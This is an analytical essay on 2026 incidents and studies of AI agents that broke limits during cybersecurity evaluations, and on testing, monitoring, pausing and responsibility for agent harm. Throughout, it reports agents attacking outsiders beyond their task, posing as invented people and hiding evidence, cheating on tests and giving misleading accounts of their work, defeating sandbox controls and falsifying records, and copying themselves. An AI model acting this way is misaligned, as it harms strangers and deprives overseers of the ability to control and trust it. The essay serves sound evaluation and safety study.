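AISI had connected its agents to the internet, so they did not have to escape. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI wanted to reproduce the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and that the agents needed to download tools. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, with the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off.

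In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files, some of them malicious, and left instructions where other people's coding assistants might read and follow them.

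The maintainer refused the code. Someone else suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, so it did no damage. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI later notified GitHub and the users the agent had contacted.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it is true that nobody lost data or ran the code on a machine that mattered. But the maintainer spent time on an attack disguised as help from people who did not exist, and a review board would count this kind of deception as a risk to participants. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

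The need to discover this behaviour does not justify testing for it on strangers. A defender of live tests could argue that if AISI had used only a sealed copy, the first agent to pressure a maintainer might have been a released product with millions of users, and its targets would not have consented either. This argument has some force as a reason to look for the behaviour, and AISI deserves credit for publishing what happened. But AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and an agent does not need permission to email people or open accounts in order to download tools.

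### What 10 runs out of 122 can tell us

Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. With so few runs, chance could easily have made this proportion higher or lower. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. AISI would have expected five or six such runs at a true rate of 4.5% and about 17 at 14%, so 10 is not very surprising at either rate.

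The overall figure combines models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

A different mix of models would have given a different total, so the 8.2% figure applies only to this test. The intervals are also too narrow because they assume each run was independent. One agent left accounts, files and an offer to collaborate on GitHub, which later agents found and used, so several of the 10 runs may have resulted from one earlier run.

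Using 8.2% as an estimate for ordinary coding work would be a worse mistake. AISI asked the agents to hack something, removed the filters that come with the public models, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Each of these conditions probably raised the rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

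OpenAI's results suggest that such conditions can have a very large effect. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the standing instructions and scaffold of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Dividing 8.2% by 100 would not give a rate for ordinary use, though, because OpenAI measured the drop on a different test and most users never ask for hacking.

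The results are still relevant to ordinary users because the behaviour also appears outside hacking tests. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data jobs that they could not finish without crossing their sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. Someone who gives an agent an ordinary but impossible job may therefore see similar behaviour, though this depends heavily on the model.

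### Whether misconfiguration explains the break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company's models had broken into three organisations during tests built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

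| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
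| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Six of the 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. But Anthropic counted only actual break-ins, across many kinds of test, while AISI counted lesser actions in one especially difficult exercise. Such rates depend heavily on which runs the evaluator includes and what the evaluator counts as an incident.

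Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Meta and Google have also blamed misconfigured tests for their own incidents. Misconfiguration fully explains how Anthropic's models gained access, because they went out through an open connection. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to defeat the controls meant to keep them in.

Being told that the network was fake only partly explains the conduct. A human tester who had been told this could be forgiven for attacking the first real machine on it. But Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package and a phone number to get the email address, and it tried to find money to pay for the number. Anthropic admitted in July that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

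In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, which had relied too much on their written reasoning. In its new assessment, Anthropic faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The best evidence comes from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted each model from a point partway through its run and changed what it could see. When Anthropic made the signs of a real network clearer, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack once there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal model kept attacking in most reruns, although it had seemed the most responsible in July because it stopped by itself.

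A false prompt and an open connection put the models in a position to attack strangers, and some of the models then ignored good reasons to stop. The misconfiguration is easier to fix than the models' behavior, and fixing it would have prevented all four incidents. But if a company fixed only the misconfiguration, its model might still do the same in the next badly configured system, which could belong to a customer. The online shop's staging environment, for example, may well contain a forgotten connection to the live one.

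### Tests in which nobody real is at risk

In September 2026, AISI reported on a test that put no outsiders at risk because it was run entirely in simulation. AISI counted how often agents, without being asked, carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others use) against targets outside their task. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

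Astra's rate was more than four times as high. This comparison is more useful than either figure alone because both models faced the same simulation. The evaluator can also repeat the simulation as often as necessary and change one detail at a time, which would be indefensible with a real maintainer. The rates don't apply to the public product, since AISI had again switched off the developer's filters.

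A model that recognises a simulation may also behave worse there than it would outside. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%, but only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is hard to tell whether they would attack a real target or acted only because they knew it was a test. A model could instead behave better in a test than elsewhere if it had learned that evaluators were watching.

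Good results can also mislead because a model that passes one scenario may fail another that nobody has built. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its eight production models carried it out, including Mythos 5, which had published real malware. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs, so the simulation could detect the behaviour in a model that had it. But before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

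Evaluators can make simulations more realistic by adding people who have agreed to take part. They could pay experienced maintainers to review code on a private copy of GitHub, after telling them that some contributors will be agents and some may lie, without saying which. The warning would make the test less realistic, because people who expect deception are more careful, but evaluators could measure this effect by varying how often deception happens. The researchers who attacked the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had also agreed to take part.

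Evaluators can then use live incidents to decide what to simulate. AISI did not anticipate that an agent would invent people to win an argument about a code change, but now that one has, any evaluator can safely simulate that situation.

### What a defensible test needs

An evaluator should have permission from the owner of every system the agent can reach, and from everyone it is likely to deal with. The shop can let its agent attack the shop's own order page, but not the servers of the company that hosts it, unless that company agrees. If the test needs outside material, the evaluator can copy it in beforehand. If a live connection is unavoidable, the network should block all connections except those on an approved list, because the limit matters most when the agent ignores its instructions.

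The agent should still get a written scope. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were off limits, and Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompts had done so. A good scope lists the permitted targets, forbids contact with anyone else and explains what the agent should do if it finds a real system. It should also let the agent report that a task is impossible, and the scoring should reward a correct report. Evaluators should check for broken tasks before the test, as AISI now plans to do.

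Someone has to watch the test while it runs and have the authority to end it. OpenAI's staff saw the warning on 27 June and let the run continue. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is a sensible default, because losing some of the evaluator's time to an unnecessary pause is much less serious than the harm a delay can do to a stranger. OpenAI has also paused some of its training since the breach.

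Whoever monitors an agent should not rely on the agent's own explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation, and about 50% when Anthropic removed those claims. The agent also must not be able to alter the records. Wijk and colleagues examined records in the OpenAI case and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

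Before the test starts, the evaluator should write down who will contact anyone the agent affects, and how soon. The evaluator should tell them what the agent accessed, when, and which credentials to replace, without waiting to finish working out why the agent did it. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July, though the earliest break-in dated from April. The two it reached had not noticed anything, so they could not have started repairs before then.

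## Where tool use becomes dangerous autonomy

People use "autonomous" to describe both the agents that broke into Hugging Face and an agent that spends all night on a tax bug without asking for help. The word covers at least seven properties, and an agent can have one without the rest. An agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete a live database with a token meant for another purpose, while an agent that works for 30 hours on an isolated copy may never affect an outsider.

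| Property | What would count as evidence | What people can mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Working long without help | Success on tasks that take skilled people many hours | A long running time, which may only mean repeated failure |
| Choosing means nobody specified | A route to the goal that no instruction described | Following a hint in the prompt |
| Exceeding permission | An action beyond a limit that was in the agent's instructions or visible on the system | Confusing a live system with a test copy |
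| Concealing it | A report or altered record that contradicts what the agent did and makes discovery less likely | A careless summary |
| Gaining resources | Money, accounts or computing power that nobody gave it | Spending a budget its owner set |
| Copying itself | A working copy on a machine its owner doesn't control | Starting helper agents through a feature its owner provided |
| Building successors | A better model that agents designed, trained and tested | Writing code that human researchers asked for |

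Owners want an agent that can work for a long time and decide for itself how to reach a goal, but they have almost no use for one that exceeds its permissions or hides what it has done. An agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or create successors matters mainly because it could make the agent harder to stop.

It also matters whether the evidence shows an ability or a tendency. If an agent copies itself when researchers ask it to, they have learned that it can, but not whether it would ever try unasked.

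### Two cases from 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a team from the Alignment Research Center (the team later became METR) test whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. In the reasoning that the testers had asked it to write out, the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

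The test fell well short of proving that GPT-4 could hire and deceive people by itself, though many people took it as proof. People carried out the model's actions on the website and gave it some guidance. OpenAI reported that the versions the team tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gaining resources. But the model did choose to lie to a stranger when nobody had told it to lie. It didn't hide the lie from its testers, who could read its plan.

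A month later, an anonymous user ran a modified copy of Auto-GPT, the self-prompting program, under the name ChaosGPT and gave it five aims, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It searched the web for powerful weapons and tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined. It also posted threats on Twitter until the company suspended its account.

An agent's stated goal is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. ChaosGPT was told to destroy humanity but had almost no ability to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to complete a benchmark, and they did far more damage.

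### How long agents can work

METR measures the first property with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more.

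The 16-hour figure measures how long a person would take, so the agent may need far less time. The agent also fails half of such tasks, so an owner can't count on it to complete two days' work.

The estimate is also uncertain for models that complete nearly every task. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Without them, horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours would produce much the same results. METR therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. AISI had the same problem with hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed almost all of AISI's longest tasks, even with a limit on how much text they could process. Without the limit, AISI could not have calculated a reliable horizon.

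The trend is better established than the latest values. Help Net Security reports that, in METR's data, the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

Longer horizons make the other properties more serious because agents do more between human checks. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that agents often work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

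### Breaking limits and hiding it

An agent that can choose how to reach a goal will sometimes break rules to reach it. AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five cheated at least once, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI defines cheating as breaking a stated rule or going outside the bounds of the task to reach the goal. When a set-up error made one test impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

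The more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on how a developer trained a model than on its ability. If so, a buyer can't assume that a weaker model is more likely to stay within its limits, or that the next model won't have the same problem.

When AISI asked models about their cheating, they named it and called it wrong less than half the time. AE Studio's agents were much more forthcoming, but AISI's result shows that the log still needs to be checked even when an agent's answer is reassuring.

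METR's list of 44 incidents provides the best public evidence on concealment. METR scores each incident for overreach, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

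The 25 cases are 57% of the list, but this doesn't mean that 57% of overreaching agents hide what they did. METR took 18 of the 44 cases from its own tests, choosing those that looked most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports and only three from OpenAI's, a difference that may reflect what each company publishes more than how its agents behave. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade severity, although seven of the cases involved that model.

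METR describes these agents as acting "deliberately", while AISI doesn't think models that cheat are trying to deceive anyone. An owner can judge an agent's report without settling what the agent intended. If the log shows that the agent copied a password and the agent reported that it didn't, the report is unsafe to rely on.

METR's reassuring result about logs was soon out of date, because in July OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of some of their records. METR and Redwood Research later reported a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

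### Gaining resources

Agents have already obtained resources that nobody gave them. During the Hugging Face attack, agents used computing space that belonged to other companies' customers, and in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 opened an email account and looked for money to pay for a phone number. In both cases, the agents were trying to finish a task. An agent that kept accounts or money after its task ended would be evidence of something more serious.

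In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected the robustness of potential rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

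The July attack only partly fits this description. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, but it didn't know that hundreds of them were working together against another company.

### Making copies

AISI tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

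An agent that averages 60% on separate tasks would probably copy itself in fewer than 60% of attempts, because it would have to complete several stages in a row without anybody noticing. If there were four stages and each succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep access to it. AISI therefore thought them unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and warned that even success on its simplified tasks might not carry over. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* notes that AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

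Those models are now old, and a more recent experiment covers the stages where they struggled. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether agents could break into vulnerable computers and install working copies of themselves. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In one run, an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

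This was still a test environment. The agent in that run used Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, so it didn't have to steal its parameters from a developer's guarded servers, as an agent using a closed model would. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about agents spreading on their own. That seems right for now, because a criminal can already start as many copies of an open-weight model as he can pay for. But copies that agents made on other people's machines would keep running after somebody shut down the original, and tracing them across four countries would require help from each country's government.

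### Building successors

Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so agents already help build the models that will replace them. Nobody has publicly shown agents doing the whole job, which would include deciding what to try, running the training and judging the result.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the Senate hearing that his personal guess was a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said people would then resemble a company's board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI to understand what was happening. The supervision problem he describes doesn't depend on the date, and it already exists in milder form wherever a reviewer approves code after reading only the agent's summary.

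### The case against full autonomy

In January 2025, eighteen months before AI agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face published a warning about agents, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* It argues that the risks to people grow as they give agents more control, and that the freedom that makes agents useful also makes them dangerous. Developers don't have to predict everything an agent will do, which means they can't rule out harmful actions. Actions that look safe individually can also cause harm when combined. The following month, the company's ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors argued against building fully autonomous agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

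Their position is less sweeping than the title suggests, since they think semi-autonomous agents may do more good than harm. The problem is how they define full autonomy. Their five-level scale measures how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code, and Hugging Face calls this a "fully autonomous agent". By that definition, the online shop's coding agent is fully autonomous as soon as it writes and runs a test of its own, even if it is confined to a container with no credentials.

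Hugging Face draws the line there on the grounds that an agent that can run its own code could "override all human control". This goes too far as a general claim, because a sandbox and a server's permissions limit what any code can do, whoever wrote it. But the concern has some basis, since OpenAI's agents used code they wrote to defeat the controls that were supposed to keep them offline.

The argument works better if it applies to each property separately. A company could let an agent write code and choose its own methods indefinitely, but give it no way to obtain money, accounts or computing power without a person's approval. It could also decline to use a model that often exceeds its permissions in tests. These limits would keep most of what people want from coding agents, whereas a ban on running new code would rule out such agents.

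### Whether plans in plain English make agents safer

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are much more hopeful in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, written when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models. They compare agents built on language models with earlier ones that learned by pursuing a numerical reward, which designers easily get wrong. For example, researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick, and it learned to flip the brick over. Another agent learned to open chests with keys when keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it kept collecting more than it could use.

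A designer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, or explain that keys are only for opening chests. The language model can already distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. The agent also stores its goals and plans as English sentences, so people can read them and stop a dangerous plan.

To show how much this could matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from earlier estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence, by which they mean an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals. Each probability below is also conditional on the steps above it.

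| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With small reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems try to gain power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| People lose control for good | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This amounts to a catastrophe for humanity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer these figures as illustrations because they find it hard to assign exact probabilities. The reductions in the third row depend on people being able to detect a dangerous agent by reading its plans and then disable it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that weaker AI systems could do some of this reading.

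### What monitoring found in 2026

Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the third row. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. AISI's earlier study of cheating found that models often wrote no reasoning about the step in which they cheated, so in those cases there was no plan to read.

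Even a full explanation can mislead. AISI rebuilt its July incident as a simulation and examined why Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently wrote that these people were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. These findings are harder to dismiss than an earlier study of biased written reasoning, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini played down partly because they couldn't reproduce its result with GPT-4.

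AI models that review agents' records can also be too trusting. METR used AI models to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' reasoning often swayed them. He called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The reviewing models were similar to the ones they were checking, and there is little reason to expect weaker models to do better.

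If readable plans don't make dangerous agents easier to stop, the third row goes back to 40%. The total then rises from 0.05% to about 0.5% with the large reductions, and from 1.9% to about 3.7% with the small ones. Both totals are still well below 10%, because most of the remaining reduction comes from the first row, which is based on the idea that telling an agent what to do makes it easy to align.

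That idea has problems too. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, so they understood the limit. One likely reason is that developers still use numerical rewards. They train language models by rewarding success on tasks that software scores, and a model can learn to satisfy the scorer instead of the instruction, much as the earlier agent learned to flip the brick. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued that the language model inside an agent isn't told that its output drives actions, and so has no reason to mislead. That is no longer true of coding agents, because developers train the models to use tools and the scaffold describes those tools to them.

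Plain language still helps investigators, who know that the July agents recognised the limit because the agents wrote it down. A written plan to attack someone is strong evidence of danger and should stop the run, but a harmless-looking plan is much weaker evidence of safety. This is another reason for a monitor to judge the agent's actions before reading its justification.

### Agents that obey the wrong people

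In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024), Yum argues that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave out half the problem by setting aside deliberate misuse. If plain English makes it easier to align an agent with what its user wants, it also makes this easier for users who want to do harm. Governments, criminals and armies have strong reasons to build harmful systems, so they will then probably build more of them. Yum adds that even a false belief that agents are easy to direct could tempt people to try. A careless or misinformed user could also give an agent a harmful goal without realising it.

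Yum argues that language agents raise the risk of misuse, and the use of coding agents for extortion and espionage since he wrote supports this. He also claims that language agents will probably do more harm than good overall. He admits that this is more speculative, and it requires an estimate of the benefits as well as the harms. He also overlooks how much the harm depends on an agent's ability. For example, ChaosGPT's user gave it a terrible goal in clear English, but it only produced some unpleasant tweets.

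The evidence that agents often ignore limits weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hopeful argument more than Yum's, though both assume that agents do what their users want. Agents that pursue goals well but respect limits badly are more useful to criminals than to careful owners. A hospital needs an agent that completes the task and leaves everyone else's systems alone, while a thief only needs the task completed and doesn't much mind if the agent also damages a stranger's server.

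### Pausing and restarting

One response to agents that exceed their permissions is to stop building or using them until they improve. OpenAI tried a short version of this in September 2026. On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond what was asked of them while searching US government websites over the summer. Hours later, it said it had paused training of its latest models. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was its second pause in three months. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

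The Straits Times reports that OpenAI paused training because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that month. The timing had made the government websites look like the cause. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

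The pause quickly did some good. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool widely used on the web, so fixing it protects many people outside OpenAI. Barring internet access also removes the easiest way for a model in training to reach a stranger. But the restriction doesn't change how the model tends to behave, and customers will want to connect the finished model to the internet.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how the company dropped the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is a good reason to withhold a model, and more precise than a general worry about autonomy. The series continued, and by 1 December AISI had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

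### Whether everyone should slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more than single pauses. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

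Others rejected a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators at the 30 September hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

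The objection about China matters more the longer a pause lasts. If the task length that models can handle doubles every 4.2 months, the six days between OpenAI's announcement and its restart would set the company back about 3% on that measure. A company that paused for six months while its rivals continued on the trend would fall behind by a factor of about 2.7. The objection is weak against short pauses to fix a known problem, but much stronger against one company or country stopping alone for half a year. AISI has estimated that open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones, so a long pause by the leading companies could also make the strongest models available to anyone.

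People who want a slowdown can reply that this is why Amodei asks for coordination. They can also point out that measurement is falling behind. METR can't reliably measure the newest models' time horizons, and AISI finds new systems harder to monitor. If developers keep improving models at the present rate, they will be deciding what is safe to release with less and less evidence. Zuckerberg's example doesn't solve this problem, because a company that delays its own model still has to know what to look for.

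A slowdown would help only if people used the time to build better tests and fix what they found, as OpenAI did on a small scale. Someone also has to decide when the work is good enough. In October OpenAI made that decision itself, and three weeks later METR and Redwood Research had not verified its fixes. Evaluators inside the company could check whether such fixes work before training restarts, but they would need the right to publish their objections. METR's review in early 2026 let any company withdraw silently, and METR admitted that needing good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements.

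## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

After an agent harms someone, asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who should repair it, or whom a court could order to pay. The answers can differ. Suppose the online shop's agent releases a faulty fix and 200 customers pay sales tax twice. The employee who started the agent helped cause this, but she may not deserve blame if she tested the fix carefully and the fault was very hard to find. The shop still has a duty to refund the customers, because it has their money. If it refuses, a court could hold it liable even if nobody there was careless.

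The agent is also one of the causes, but it has no money to refund the customers, so they need to know which person or organisation is responsible.

### Three accounts of responsibility

Happe and colleagues compare using an agent to appointing a human representative. On this view, someone who delegates a task is responsible for whatever the representative could foreseeably do, and can't pass all of that responsibility to the tool's maker or the model's developer. The comparison assumes that nobody built the model for malicious purposes or hid a back door or harmful instructions in the model or the tool.

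This delegation account works well when the user knows roughly as much as anyone else about how the model behaves. But the developer often knows far more. For example, before Anthropic published its test results, a customer could hardly have foreseen how often Mythos 5 would try to leave its sandbox.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of distributed moral responsibility starts from harms that result from many people's actions, none of which is good or bad by itself. As Happe and colleagues describe it, everyone who causally contributed is by default responsible for the whole harm rather than a share of it, whatever they intended, although this default can be overridden. This gives everyone a reason to take care, and nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming someone else.

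Floridi's default of full responsibility is too broad as an account of blame. If an agent stole files by downloading them with cURL, the default would hold cURL's volunteer maintainers fully responsible. They could easily rebut this, but people who gave away a good tool shouldn't have to. The default is more convincing as a rule about repair and prevention for companies that profit from an agent and can change it.

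A third account holds that sometimes nobody is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave a "responsibility gap". It is fair to blame people only for what they could have foreseen and prevented, and the makers of such machines may be unable to do either. But someone who releases a system knowing that she can't predict it may be to blame for taking that risk, even if she could not have foreseen the particular harm. And even when nobody is to blame, the duty to repair the harm remains, as in the case of the overcharged customers.

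### When someone swaps in a stronger model

Happe and colleagues test these ideas on an imaginary hacking agent. Its maker builds in the best available safeguards to keep it from attacking systems outside its scope. Later, the user replaces the agent's model, or the model's provider upgrades it. The rest of the tool hasn't changed, but the new model is capable enough to get past the safeguards. Nobody could reasonably have anticipated this when the maker built the tool.

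One argument against blaming the maker is that it would mean "backdating accountability" to a time when the maker had neither the knowledge nor the means to prevent the harm. The maker still contributed to the outcome and may have other duties, such as warning users once the problem is known.

Under the delegation account, the user is clearly responsible if she made the swap, because she replaced a tested combination with an untested one and ran it without testing it. If the provider upgraded the model without telling her, she may have had no reason to test again, and the provider is a better candidate for blame. Under Floridi's account, all three would be responsible by default, and the maker could rebut that default by showing what was knowable at the time.

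The example doesn't establish a responsibility gap, because it assumes only that the maker couldn't have foreseen the problem when building the tool. Whoever later swaps the model knows more. There would be a gap only if they also couldn't have foreseen the failure at the time of the swap, even after reasonable tests.

The stipulation is also becoming harder to satisfy, since newer models have already made hacking agents such as Cochise far more successful. A maker can predict that a future model might defeat a safeguard, even if it can't predict how. It should therefore list the models it has tested and have the tool refuse others by default. Users of an open-source tool could remove that check, but it would then be clear that they had taken the risk.

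### Dividing the PocketOS loss

Four companies contributed to the loss of PocketOS's database. If any one of them had acted differently, the loss would probably have been avoided or much smaller. Causation alone is therefore not enough to divide responsibility among them. A more useful comparison is what each company could have foreseen and how easily it could have prevented the harm.

| Company | What it could have done | Share of the blame |
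|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup elsewhere | Large |
| Cursor, the coding-tool vendor | Made destructive calls wait for a person's approval | Some, depending on the settings PocketOS chose and what Cursor had promised |
| Anthropic, the model developer | Trained the model not to use a credential meant for another purpose | Uncertain without reruns |
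| Railway, the cloud provider | Delayed deletions through its API and kept backups separate from the volume | Large |

Railway bears a large share of the blame because it already delayed deletions made on its website, so it knew that people delete things by mistake. It could also have protected every customer with one change, which it made after the incident. PocketOS says it didn't know how powerful the token was, which makes it less to blame for leaving the token in a file. But it is still to blame for having no usable backup less than three months old, since a disk failure or a careless employee could have caused the same loss.

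Anthropic's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. A model that uses a stray access token to delete a storage volume has behaved badly, but how much Anthropic could have done about it depends on how often this model behaved that way and whether the company knew. Nobody has published reruns that would show how often it happened.

PocketOS had the first duty to help the car rental firms, whoever was to blame, because they had paid it for a working service. It could then ask Railway or Cursor to contribute. The customers who arrived to collect their cars did nothing to cause the loss and had no say in any of these decisions.

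### What the terms of service shift to users

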